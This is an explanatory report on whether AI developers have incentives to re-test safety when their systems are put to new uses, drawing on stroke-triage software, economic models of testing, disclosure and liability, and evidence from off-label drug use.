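# Incentives for AI developers to re-evaluate safety for new uses

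## What counts as a new use, and who could test for it

AI developers usually test their systems for safety before release, and they choose the tests with some use in mind. After release, people find other uses for the systems. They ask a general chatbot for medical advice, or let a model that previously only wrote text send emails and spend money from live accounts. A new use is a task, user group, setting or level of access to tools that the system's existing safety tests were not designed to cover. A re-evaluation is a fresh safety study designed for the new use and carried out or commissioned by the party responsible for that use.

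Re-evaluations cost money, and often no law requires them. Whether developers (the companies that train the models) have an incentive to pay for them anyway depends a good deal on who knows about the new use and who can test it.

In medicine, a product's intended use is the purpose its maker states for it, and many legal duties depend on that statement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves products for particular purposes, and when doctors use them for other purposes, this is called off-label use. The term can also describe any use of an AI system outside its stated purpose.

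Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, gives an example of how this could happen. Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke analyses CT scans of the head and notifies a clinician when it detects signs of a blocked large artery or of bleeding, so that the clinician can look at that scan sooner. It is cleared only for this use. Kim worries that doctors will notice how often a notification precedes a confirmed stroke and begin to treat the notification as the diagnosis. This habit could become part of the standard of care before anyone has measured how reliable it is.

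Kim says this could happen, not that doctors have done it with this product, but the worry has some basis. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter about stroke-triage software in general, the FDA told doctors that information from real-world use suggested some of them might not know what the software was for. It warned that relying on the software for diagnosis could lead to missed strokes, injury or death.

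### Why a safety result belongs to a setting

The FDA cleared the triage tool in November 2023, and a public summary from its maker, Brainomix, describes the tests behind the clearance. Brainomix ran the software on 267 past scans, 112 of which came from patients with a blocked large artery. The software flagged 68.75% of the blockages (its sensitivity), missing 35 of the 112, and correctly left unflagged 89.57% of the scans without a blockage (its specificity).

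Whether that is safe depends on what happens next. Under the cleared use, a clinician reads every scan whether or not the software flags it, and every patient gets angiography, a scan that shows the blood vessels directly. A patient the software misses loses an earlier place in the queue. If doctors instead treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear, nobody will be looking for the blocked arteries in those 35 patients. The software's sensitivity is the same in both cases, but the consequence of a miss is different, and no test of the software alone could have measured that difference.

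Some results do carry over to the diagnostic use. The estimated time from scan to notification, between 62 and 134 seconds, doesn't depend on how a doctor reads the notification. Sensitivity and specificity should also roughly hold if the patients and scanners resemble those in the test. But the share of flagged patients who really have a blockage depends on how common blockages are. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT*, a 2026 study of another stroke detector, reports that 92% of alerts were right in a group where about two thirds of patients had a blockage. The researchers estimated that, at the same sensitivity and specificity, this figure would fall to 71.5% if 30% of patients had one. At the Brainomix tool's own rates, only about 42% of its flags would be right in a hospital where one patient in ten has a blockage.

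The result most likely to tempt a doctor to use the software instead of angiography is its comparison with radiologists. On plain CT scans, the radiologists found about 48% of the blockages, some 20 percentage points fewer than the software. But *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that blockages are hard to see on plain CT outside specialist settings, which is why stroke teams use angiography. Outperforming radiologists on plain CT therefore doesn't show that the software can replace angiography.

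The setting can shift when the patients change, not only when the task does. The clearance covers adults within 24 hours of their first symptoms, on scanners from three manufacturers, and it excludes people who have recently had brain surgery. Even within those limits, the software found about 85% of blockages in patients under 50 and 62% in patients of 70 and over. The groups were small and the error ranges overlap, but a hospital with mostly elderly patients should not assume the software will match its average performance there. The standard remedy is external validation, which means testing the system on data or at sites that were not used to build it. Kim cites a review in which 70 of 86 radiology systems did worse on outside data. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) cautions that success at one outside site does not guarantee success at the next.

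A model's permissions can change without any change to the model itself. The triage tool cannot remove a scan from the reading queue. If it could, a scan with a blockage the tool missed might never be read. Letting a language model send emails it previously only drafted is the same kind of change.

The model itself can also change. Developers often update a system by retraining part of it, and small alterations can have large effects. Kim describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained a language model called BERT, changing only the random starting point of its final layer each time, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Several laws therefore impose new duties after a "substantial modification", though each defines the term differently.

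It is hardest to tell when a new use began if users change their habits gradually, because nobody decides to adopt it. A doctor might read flagged scans first, as intended, then start reading the unflagged ones a little faster, and then start trusting the software on smaller arteries too. That last step matters because stroke software tends to do worse on smaller arteries. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* (2026) reports one evaluation in which sensitivity was above 87.3% for blockages in the main trunk of the brain's middle artery but 69.2% for those in its next branches.

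### Four routes to a new use

A new use arises most simply when the developer launches a product for it. The developer then knows about the use before anyone else, holds the model and much of the test data, and can test before the first sale. Developers of general-purpose models can publish the results in a system card, the customary report of a model's safety tests at release. Many also have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and when.

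Brainomix has taken this route more than once. In February 2025, the FDA cleared a different Brainomix product, e-ASPECTS, under a rule for diagnostic software, separately from the triage tool. The triage tool's scope has also grown. Its 2023 clearance excluded one kind of bleeding, isolated subarachnoid haemorrhage, but its August 2025 clearance dropped that exclusion. The maker's summary now gives a sensitivity for subarachnoid haemorrhage of 85.71%, with a wide range of uncertainty from 61% to 98%. The 2023 summary gave no figure. The company reported the old comparison with radiologists unchanged, which is reasonable for a part of the job that stayed the same. Brainomix supported the wider use with evidence, but a regulator was reviewing the file, so nobody can infer from this what the company would have done unasked.

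A developer can also advertise a use without building anything. Again it knows about the use, since its own staff wrote the copy, and it could test the claim before publishing it. Under the legal rule of substantiation, an advertiser must hold adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it. The risk is that evidence for one claim ends up supporting another. A brochure for the triage tool might say that it "finds blockages radiologists miss". The reader study would support that wording, but a busy doctor would take it as an invitation to diagnose. Real publicity can raise milder questions about whether the evidence fits the claim. AuntMinnie's *Brainomix stroke software granted FDA clearance* reported that when Brainomix won clearance for a feature that estimates how much brain tissue a stroke has damaged, the company cited a study of more than 450,000 patients. That study concerned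 the company's 360 software, of which the new feature is one part.

The third route is through an application builder, a company that adapts someone else's model into a product for a particular use. Suppose a firm fed the triage tool's notifications into a language model that drafted radiology reports. The firm would know exactly what it was selling and could test the drafts, but it could not retrain the detector or look inside it. Brainomix could do both, but might know only that it had a new customer. A good test needs both knowledge of the new use and access to the detector, and each company would have only one of these.

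Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, describe how much harder this becomes when a product is built on a language model. They imagine one that helps general practitioners spot lung cancer in X-rays. A doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess instead, and it answers. The builder tested it for cancer, but a single typed request has created another use. They also doubt that the usual tests measure how well a model handles clinical work at all. Evaluators judged Google's Med-PaLM, a language model adapted to medicine, on its answers to medical exam questions, which differ from a doctor's daily work.

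That lung-abscess request is partly an example of the last route, in which users adopt a use unprompted. Kim's doctors are another. Users are the first to know about such a use, but they may not think of it as new. Vivek Bansal, a doctor quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, suggested that any over-reliance on stroke software may come from teams trying to do what is best for a patient in very little time. Some professionals would openly defend such uses. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a 2025 pilot survey, respondents split over whether clinicians should use AI only for its designed purpose, and some feared that such a rule would stifle innovation.

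The deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the finished system to work, is the obvious candidate to test an unprompted use. A hospital, for example, has the patients, the angiograms and the eventual outcomes. The developer could also test the use once it found out about it. European device law gives it some reason to find out, because makers must watch for off-label use after a product goes on sale, as Onitiu and colleagues point out. But if the developer relies on complaints, it will find out late.

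### Testing in the new setting, or reasoning from the old one

Off-label use is common in medicine and often good for patients. Kim draws on a 2024 *Nature Medicine* article by Meera Krishnamoorthy, Michael Sjoding and Jenna Wiens, which separates two kinds of support that could justify such use. Empirical support comes from testing the model in the off-label setting, on enough cases to measure how well it works there. Mechanistic support comes from a "qualitative evaluation of the difference between the off-label use and the approved use", and is available only when people understand how the system reaches its outputs.

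Kim explains the difference with a catheter and a pill. A peripherally inserted central catheter is a thin tube that runs through a vein. Doctors use it off-label in many ways, and they can judge a proposed use from the tube's diameter, number of channels and flow rate. Adderall, a drug for attention deficit disorder, also suppresses appetite, and one physician prescribed it to about 800 children for weight loss. Finding that effect, or a safe dose for weight loss, required tests because nobody could have worked out either from the drug's intended mechanism.

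AI systems built by machine learning mostly resemble the pill. The triage tool is a slightly better case than many because its maker discloses what the software measures: unusually bright vessels, and darker regions of tissue that may signal damage. A doctor can infer that the software will probably miss a blockage that leaves neither sign. This mechanistic argument is useful, but it is a reason not to rely on the tool. An argument for relying on it would need to establish that the software responds to the right features in a particular patient, and the software neither marks the image nor reveals its intermediate results. Such reasoning can justify caution about a new use much more easily than it can show that the use is safe.

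Kim finds the distinction more helpful for diagnosing what is wrong with device regulation than for fixing it. He thinks even empirical tests of the model would fall short without clinical trials that observe what practitioners do with it. He is right about the trials, because old scans can't show how far a doctor defers to a notification. But his complaint that device review requires no testing needs some qualification here, since Brainomix did test its tool with some care, though as a triage tool.

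### What a re-evaluation costs

Testing whether the triage tool could safely serve as a diagnosis would require experts and data. In the 2023 study, three experienced neuroradiologists had to agree on whether each patient had a blockage. The data would have to come from ordinary patients in the order they arrived, including those with smaller blockages and those with none, each with an angiogram for comparison. A collection of old scans with many clear-cut strokes would not be suitable. The necessary data gets more expensive as the use gets broader.

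The next step is a trial, such as *CATalyze-AI* (2026), which compared decisions about transferring patients before and after several hospitals introduced stroke software. Trials take time, during which either the product is delayed or people go on using it untested. Regulatory review can be faster. The FDA received the triage tool's 2025 application on 27 June and cleared it on 26 August.

The remaining deterrent is the chance of a bad result. The CATalyze-AI researchers had hoped the software would speed up transfers and spare some patients extra imaging. The software did not speed up decisions, and the expected saving in imaging did not appear, though wider use of angiography during the study made the comparison less clear. Such a result is valuable to patients and hospitals, but a company selling the product has paid for a finding it would rather not have, which a customer or a court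 may later read.

### Four answers

Opinions differ on who should bear these costs, and on whether anyone will do so without compulsion.

One view is that developers will re-evaluate safety for new uses only if the law requires it. Kim would let the FDA refuse to clear a device because of uses other than the one its manufacturer states, and Davis (2024), in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, argues for replacing the agency's non-binding guidance with binding rules. If this view is right, re-evaluations should occur mostly where a law requires them.

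Others would rely on reputation and liability, arguing that a developer that fears lawsuits and lost customers will test without being told to. If they are right, there should be a number of voluntary re-tests, and visible penalties for companies that skip them. But liability may not always encourage caution. Kim notes a hypothesis that fear of being sued could lead doctors to rely on an AI system's output more than on their own judgement.

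One could also argue that deployers or application builders should do the testing, since they know the use and can observe its setting, but they may not be able to. Davis doubts that doctors have the expertise to judge an AI device off-label, and Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024) describe hospital IT budgets as thin in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*.

The last answer is that independent evaluators could do the testing. A first-party evaluation is one that the developer runs or reports on its own system, and a third-party evaluation is one by somebody else, who may be wholly independent or paid by the developer. Outsiders have less reason to fear a bad result, but they still need access to the system, funding, and a way to learn that the new use exists.

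## What economic models predict about paying for safety tests

When people start using a model for something new, its developer can pay for a safety study or do nothing. Suppose the model has a serious fault in the new use with probability p, the fault would do harm worth H, and the developer would end up bearing a share s of that harm through compensation, refunds and lost customers. A test that finds the fault in time saves the developer p·s·H on average. Publishing a good result may also bring in revenue, V, which is again an average because the result may not be good. The study itself costs C, and waiting for it costs D in delayed sales. So the developer gains from testing if

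p·s·H + V − D > C.

In an example with invented figures, p is 10%, H is $100m, C is $2m, V and D are zero, and the fault costs nothing to fix once found. A developer that bears 10% of the harm (s = 10%) expects to save 10% × 10% × $100m, or $1m, by testing. The test costs $2m, so the developer skips it, even though it is worth $10m to society. The developer would pay for the test only if s were above 20%.

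Skipping a test is sometimes the right choice. If the chance of a fault were 1%, the study would prevent only $1m of harm on average, and the $2m would be better spent elsewhere. With the other figures unchanged, society gains from the test whenever p is above 2%, but a developer with a 10% share gains only when p is above 20%. Between 2% and 20%, the test is worth running, but the developer loses money by running it.

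### What makes the developer's share small

Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives two reasons why the threat of lawsuits may not make a company pay for all the harm it causes. The company may be unable to pay, or its victims may never sue. If an application builder with $5m in assets causes $100m of harm, it can pay at most 5% of that, whatever a court orders. If there is also only an even chance that anyone sues, its expected share is at most 2.5%. New uses make lawsuits even less likely. For example, a doctor may assume a stroke patient's scan is clear because software didn't flag it, and the patient may never learn that software was involved.

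Assuming that repairs are free also overstates the test's value. Suppose that fixing the fault costs $12m. A developer that bears 10% of the $100m harm would lose only $10m by leaving the fault alone, so it would not pay for the repair, and the test is worth nothing to it. Society would still benefit from spending $12m to avoid $100m of harm. Tests also miss faults, and one that catches half of all serious faults is worth half as much as one that catches them all.

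Delay can deter a developer from running a test that is only slightly worth its cost. At a share of 25%, the original test is worth $2.5m to the developer and costs $2m, so losing $600,000 in sales to a delay would make it not worth running. Revenue from a good result can encourage testing. At a share of 10%, the developer would test if it expected more than $1m in extra revenue.

That revenue could come from several places. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, considered three commercial reasons for safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI: reputation, regulation and usefulness. By usefulness they mean that some safety work also improves the product. Their example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. A study of a chatbot's advice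 on drug doses might partly pay for itself this way, because the company can sell better advice, but a study of how far patients over-trust the chatbot probably wouldn't. Reputation is harder to assess because it depends on what customers infer from a published test and from the lack of one.

### What customers should make of silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why buyers should take it as bad news when a seller knows its product's quality but doesn't disclose it. Imagine four developers that have each measured the harm their product does per customer, at $1, $4, $8 and $11. Customers pay less for a product that they expect to harm them. If all four developers stay silent, customers assume the average harm, $6. The $1 and $4 developers can charge more if they publish their results, so they do. Customers now know that the silent products average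 $9.50, which gives the $8 developer a reason to publish too. Only the $11 developer is left, and customers can infer its result from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, developers would publish their tests without a law requiring it.

Customers can take a seller's silence as a sign of bad test results only if they know the seller has tested. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that someone who stays silent may have nothing to report. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, include this possibility in a model where companies can pay to learn how dangerous their products are, but customers cannot see whether a company has paid.

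In a hypothetical market, twelve developers sell products whose harm per customer is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $12. Nine test their products, and the other three find a study too expensive. Customers end up assuming that a product with no published result does $8 of harm, so developers who test publish results below $8 and withhold those above it. On average, three of the nine testers withhold their results, and their products average $10 of harm. The three untested products average $6. The average across both groups is therefore $8, which matches what customers assumed.

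A developer that knows its product does $11 of harm can pass for one whose product does $8, because customers can't tell it apart from companies that never tested. The untested products are no worse than average, but customers value them at $2 less, and their makers can't easily prove that they never tested. Polinsky and Shavell assume that even a hired auditor couldn't certify that a company has no hidden test results.

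If only three of the twelve developers tested, customers would expect about $6.43 of harm from a developer that stayed silent, barely more than the $6 average. Silence therefore hurts a developer least where testing is rare, and customers have no reason to expect a test for an unplanned new use. This weakens the argument that reputation will make developers re-evaluate. Reputation could work well in a market where everyone already tests, but it gives the first developer much less reason to start.

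### When a duty to publish discourages testing

An obvious remedy is to make developers publish whatever they find. Polinsky and Shavell show that this can leave the public with fewer tests.

In the earlier case, where nine of the twelve developers test, one of them might have a million customers and lose a dollar off its price, but no sales, for each dollar of expected harm. Before testing, it sells at an $8 discount because customers are suspicious of its silence. A test has a two-in-three chance of a result below $8. Those results average $4, so publishing one raises the price by $4 on average. If the result is above $8, the developer doesn't publish it and its price doesn't change. The test is therefore worth two thirds of $4, or about $2.67 per customer. That comes to $2.67m in total, so the developer profits from testing if the test costs $2m.

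If the state instead requires developers to publish their test results and can enforce this, a developer can no longer hide a bad result by staying silent. Customers therefore take silence to mean that the developer hasn't tested, and they assume the average harm of $6. A test might reveal a higher or lower figure, but the average result is $6, so the developer's expected gain from testing is zero. It doesn't spend the $2m on a test, and the actual harm remains unknown.

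The duty to disclose test results weakens a developer's incentive to test in two ways. Developers that test can no longer hide a bad result, and those that don't test are no longer suspected of hiding one.

Polinsky and Shavell's own result is less stark because a company in their model can change its price in response to what it learns, so a test has some value to the company even when publication is compulsory. With a straight-line demand curve, that value is half of what the information is worth to society. It is always lower than under voluntary publication. Companies produce more results when publication is voluntary, but they hide the bad ones, whereas compulsory publication lets customers see every result that exists. Polinsky and Shavell find that either system can be better overall. They looked for a simple condition that determines which is better in a given case but didn't find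 one.

The model probably understates the value of hidden tests, because its companies choose how carefully to make a product before they learn how dangerous it is. A test in the model can therefore change the price and who buys, but it can't lead to a repair. A developer that secretly finds and fixes a fault in a health chatbot still protects its users, but every other developer has to find the fault for itself.

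Polinsky and Shavell note that the chilling effect disappears if firms must run the tests as well as publish the results, but they add that regulators rarely know enough to order the right tests. In their examples, US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke was toxic. A heavier rider is a small change in use that was easy to predict, and it will be harder to write a testing rule for uses that nobody has predicted.

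### Rivals who read the study

Publishing a study also gives its contents to competitors. Polinsky and Shavell avoid this problem by assuming that every company in their economic model has a different product. That assumption often doesn't hold for AI companies, since several application builders may use the same underlying AI model.

Suppose five builders sell health apps based on one developer's model, and a $2m study of how that model handles questions about medicines would be worth $1m to each of them. The study would be worth $5m to them in total, but none would gain enough to pay for it alone, and each would prefer that someone else paid. They could share the cost, or the developer could pay and recover the money through its fees, since it sells to all five. The developer's ability to spread the cost in this way is one of the better economic arguments for making developers responsible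 for such studies.

A builder that pays for a safety study could keep the results private. Delaney and colleagues give commercial disadvantage as a reason why AI companies might leave safety research unpublished. But a private study brings in no revenue from reassured customers, so the builder gives up V to keep its results from rivals. How much rivals gain from a published study depends on how similar the uses are. A study of one app with one group of patients gives only limited evidence about another app with different instructions and patients, which limits free-riding.

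### Liability and the value of not knowing

Courts can raise the developer's share of the harm, but the effect on testing depends on how the law treats ignorance.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does however careful it was. As De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) note in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies this principle to AI products. If the rule works perfectly, s is 100%, and the $2m test in the first example is worth $10m to the developer, the same as it is worth to society. More generally, Shavell (1992) shows in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* that strict liability leads companies to learn as much about a risk as they should.

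Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. The incentive to test depends on whether that care includes looking for risks. If a court considers only whether the developer acted sensibly on what it knew, the rule discourages testing. A developer that never tested didn't know about the fault, so it pays nothing. One that tested and found the fault would have to repair it or pay for the harm. If the repair costs $5m, a developer that tests would spend $2m on the study and face a 10% chance of spending another $5m. It would spend $2.5m on average and be no better protected from lawsuits than if it hadn't tested.

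Now suppose the court asks whether a careful developer would have run the test. A developer that skips it then faces a 10% chance of paying $100m, an expected cost of $10m, so the $2m study is worth paying for. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise Shavell's conclusion that whether companies learn enough under a negligence rule depends on the details of the rule. They also report an argument by Louis Kaplow and Shavell that such a rule can lead to too much study. A company that meets the legal standard owes nothing for the harm that remains, so finding out exactly how to meet the standard can be worth more to the company than to the public.

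Liability also affects what a company wants to say about its results. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, strict liability makes disclosure rules irrelevant, because customers who expect full compensation don't care how risky the product is. This changes if customers can take precautions and courts deny compensation to those who don't. A company that pays for harm then has a reason to publish even bad results, so that customers take the right precautions. If the maker of stroke-triage software had to pay whenever doctors missed a blockage because they trusted the software too much, it would want them to know how often the software misses blockages.

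Insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company with access to insurance may prefer not to learn about a risk even when learning is free. In an invented example, a product has a 10% chance of being the dangerous kind, which would cost its developer $60m in premiums and precautions, and a 90% chance of being the safe kind, which would cost $4m. If neither the developer nor its insurer knows which it is, a policy priced at the average costs $9.6m. A test might reduce the cost of the dangerous kind to, say, $55m, because the developer could choose better precautions. The average bill would then fall by $500,000. But the developer would be exchanging a known bill of $9.6m for a 10% chance of a $55m bill and a 90% chance of a $4m one, and it might reasonably decline.

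This can happen, but doesn't always. A large company that can absorb a bad year has less need to avoid the gamble. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also describe earlier work in which they found that learning is worthwhile for a customer if insurers can't tell which customers have done so. They note that insurers usually renew liability policies every year and can charge more after a loss, so an insured company still has some reason to avoid losses.

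### Who should pay when a professional could check the answer

Unlike the older models, De Chiara and colleagues' model lets a doctor or lawyer who uses an AI system check what it produces. The expert must choose between a safe option, such as an established drug, and a risky one, such as an operation. The expert can buy a recommendation from an AI system and then pay extra to check it. The recommendation is always right when the system is reliable and right half the time by luck when it is hallucinating, so a system that is reliable 80% of the time gives the right answer 90% of the time. The developer can make the system more reliable by spending money on better data or on tests with unfamiliar cases, but the expert can't see whether it has done so.

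The expert can't see how much the developer spends, so the spending can't earn the developer a higher price, and V is zero. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that only liability will make the developer spend. But holding the developer liable gives the expert less reason to check. If the expert is liable instead, the expert checks and chooses properly, but the developer stops investing in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable is worthwhile only if it leads the expert to check. As the technology improves and checking matters less, the argument for holding the developer liable gets stronger.

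Economic models suggest that progress may not solve the problem. A better starting technology can lead experts to stop checking for errors while it is still worthwhile. And if experts get better at spotting errors, the developer may spend too little on preventing them.

A developer can also take on liability voluntarily. Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that this promise could commit Microsoft to spending more on avoiding infringement. The same logic would apply to a developer that promised to cover the harm from a named medical use. Bearing a larger share of the cost of harm would give the developer a reason to test, and customers could see that it had one.

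### How a weak safety floor can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard for application builders alone can make the final product less safe than no standard. A regulator might make builders responsible for safety because they know what their products are for.

In the simplest version of their model, a developer first builds a system with safety level b₀. A builder then raises it to a final level b₁. Revenue is r times the final safety level, and the two companies share it. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds, multiplied by a cost coefficient. Set r at 4, split the revenue equally and let both cost coefficients be 1. The payoffs are then

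developer: 2b₁ − b₀²

builder: 2b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)².

The builder moves last, so the analysis starts with its choice. Per unit, a little more safety earns the builder 2 and costs it twice the amount it has already added, so it stops when it has added exactly 1. The developer can predict that the builder will add 1 whatever the developer does, so the developer also gains from investing until it has added 1. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

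The regulator now requires the builder's product to reach a safety level of 1.8. Safety is already 2, but the requirement gives the developer a new option, which is to invest nothing. If it does, the builder must raise safety from 0 to 1.8 by itself or leave the market. That work costs the builder 1.8², or 3.24, and its half of the revenue is 3.6. It complies because the remaining 0.36 is more than it would earn by leaving. The developer collects 3.6 without spending anything, compared with the 3 it earned before, and final safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

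Without the floor, if the developer had invested nothing, the builder would still have added only 1, and the developer would have earned 2. Only the floor lets the developer pass its share of the work to the builder.

A second minimum, requiring the developer to invest at least 1, removes that option. The developer invests 1, the builder adds 1, and safety returns to 2. The table shows these cases and two others calculated from the same payoffs.

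| Floor on builder | Floor on developer | Developer invests | Final safety | Developer earns | Builder earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 | None | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.5 | None | 0.26 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With these figures, the harm occurs only with floors between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the developer would earn less than 3 by doing nothing, so it carries on as before. At 2 or above, the rule keeps safety from falling below its old level. A floor of 2.5 raises safety, but the developer invests just enough to keep the builder from giving up, and the builder earns nothing.

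Laufer and colleagues prove that such a damaging range exists for any fixed split that gives both companies some of the revenue. The range is wider when the developer's share is larger. They also find that weak floors can still backfire when the two companies bargain over the split before either starts work. In a fuller version of the model, the companies can invest in performance as well as safety. When the regulator sets a floor only for the builder, the developer tends to put its money into performance and leave safety to the builder.

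The last row of the table shows the more hopeful result in their paper. Floors of 2 on the developer and 4 on the builder double the safety level, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't reach this outcome through a non-binding agreement. Once the developer had invested 2, the builder would earn the most by investing only 3, which would give it 5 and leave the developer with 2. Expecting this, the developer wouldn't invest 2 in the first place. Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

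The economic model covers investment in safety but doesn't include testing, so it doesn't directly show whether a developer would drop its own medical tests once the law made builders responsible for medical safety. It also treats a unit of safety as the same whoever adds it. In practice, a builder that can't retrain the underlying AI model may be unable to make up for work the developer didn't do, and then a floor on builders alone could be worse than the economic model suggests. However, a weak floor on builders lowers safety only because the developer cuts back its voluntary investment, so it wouldn't have this effect if the developer does nothing about a new use today.

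### What the models take for granted

All of these models assume that somebody already knows there is a risk to investigate. A developer that hasn't noticed people using its chatbot to adjust their insulin isn't deciding whether to pay for a test of that use. The models can therefore help predict testing of a new product that a developer launches or advertises, but they are much less helpful when a new use spreads among users without being announced.

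The models also assume that people estimate the odds sensibly. If a developer would bear half the harm in the first example, it should test when the chance of a fault is above 4%. Suppose its engineers believe the chance is 1% and the hospital's doctors believe it is 15%. A study might settle the disagreement, but the developer would rely on its engineers' estimate and not run one. Polinsky and Shavell assume that customers draw the right conclusion from a company's silence, and that a company can prove a good result, for example by having a reputable outsider vouch for it. Laufer and colleagues assume that revenue rises with safety, which requires customers to recognise a safer product and pay more for it.

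The models predict more voluntary re-evaluations where developers bear a large share of the harm, where customers expect to see results, and where studies are cheap and quick. None of these papers measures the share of harm that any real developer bears or counts how many tests developers run. Finding that a developer had voluntarily re-evaluated a system wouldn't show which of these reasons, if any, led it to do so. Delaney and colleagues left companies' values out of their analysis, but they acknowledge that the beliefs of staff and leaders may lead a company to do more safety research than its commercial incentives would.

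Finding no published study of a new use is even harder to interpret, because an outsider can't tell whether the developer never tested that use or tested it and kept quiet. Customers in Polinsky and Shavell's model face the same problem. A count of published studies will therefore miss some tests, and those are more likely than the published ones to have gone badly.

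## What drug makers do when a medicine finds a new use

Drug makers have faced the same decision for decades, and outsiders can partly follow their choices because the FDA publishes the new uses it approves. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must first prove to the agency that the drug is safe and effective for the use on its label, called an indication. Eisenberg (2005), in *The Problem of New Uses*, points out that the law ties the judgements of safety and effectiveness to that use.

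The FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, so once a drug is on sale, a doctor may prescribe it to any patient for any purpose, as *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* explains. The maker needs new trials only if it wants to add the new use to the label or promote it. If doctors adopt an untested use on their own, the maker earns revenue from it without paying for a study.

Doctors often prescribe medicines for new uses. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, examined how US doctors used 160 common drugs in 2001. They classed 21% of uses as off-label and found little or no scientific support for 73% of those. This is the source of the often-repeated figure that only 27% of off-label prescribing is supported by good evidence.

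More recently, Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, studied about 1.6 million US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 and put the off-label share at 25%, compared with the earlier 21%. They counted a prescription as on-label if the patient had any condition for which the FDA had approved the drug. When they required a match with the condition recorded for that prescription, the off-label share rose to about 44%. They didn't grade the evidence behind each use, so their study doesn't update the 27% figure from 2001.

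*Off-Label Prescribing* (Dresser and Frader, 2009) notes that an off-label use is sometimes the best treatment available, or even the standard of care. But without a trial, doctors can't easily tell the good uses from the bad. The FDA approved tiagabine as an add-on treatment for partial epilepsy. *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use* (Jung, LePendu and colleagues, 2014) reports that tiagabine's off-label share rose from 20% in 1998 to 94% in 2004, and that the drug turned out to cause seizures when doctors used it as the only or main treatment.

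### How often makers add a use

The best count of the new uses that makers get approved is in *Repurposing existing drugs for new uses* (Sahragardjoonegani, Beall and colleagues, 2021), which tracks them through the exclusivity the FDA grants. When a maker wins approval for a new use with a new clinical trial, the FDA won't approve a generic copy for that use for three years if the condition is common, or seven if it is rare. The study covers the 197 small-molecule drugs (mostly conventional pills, as opposed to biological products such as antibodies) that the FDA approved between July 1997 and May 2020 and that had met generic competition by the end of that period.

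Makers added at least one use to 64 of these drugs, or 32%. Just ten drugs account for 43 of the 116 added uses. Makers added uses to 12 of the 22 cancer drugs but only 7 of the 28 heart and circulation drugs.

These figures probably make the industry look less active than it is. The count leaves out biological products, some of which have gained many uses. Adalimumab (Humira), for example, went from one indication to ten. The count also includes only approvals, so it misses trials that went badly. And some drugs may have no second use worth testing, as Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues acknowledge.

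Only 3 of the 116 new uses came after a generic had reached the market. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues estimated that makers would have added 134 uses instead of 116 if generic competition had always been at least five years away. They caution that the true effect could be larger, because even distant competition reduces what a new use will earn. Still, 18 more uses could have reached at most 18 of the 133 drugs that gained none, so patent expiry seems to better explain why makers stop adding uses than why most never start.

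### Why a maker leaves a new use untested

Part of Eisenberg's explanation is that competitors can take the sales that a trial creates. A company usually patents a molecule years before it can sell the drug, and drugs approved between 1990 and 1995 had an average of 11.7 years of patent life left at launch. Once the patent expires, a generic company can sell the same drug for its old use, and pharmacists can supply the generic when a doctor prescribes the drug for the new one.

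The original maker can patent the new use separately, but to enforce that patent it might have to sue patients, or the doctors whose prescriptions it depends on. The three-year exclusivity doesn't help much either. Generic companies can still sell the drug for its old use, and for 85 of the 98 common-disease uses in the cohort, the exclusivity expired before any generic arrived, so it covered only years when the maker had no generic competitors anyway.

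Roin (2016), in *Solving the Problem of New Uses*, argues that drug makers can't enforce their rights over a single use of a medicine because they can't see which condition a prescription is for. Health insurers often know the condition, because they require doctors to justify some prescriptions before they will pay. Roin argues that if makers had the same information, they could enforce patents on new uses and would have a reason to develop them.

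In Europe, a drug maker may even lose money on a successful trial. *Unlocking the potential of established products* (Nayroles, Frybourg and colleagues, 2017) describes how a new indication often leads health systems to renegotiate a drug's price, usually downwards. The team included staff of Ipsen, a drug maker that would benefit from the incentives the paper recommends, but the pricing rules it describes are public.

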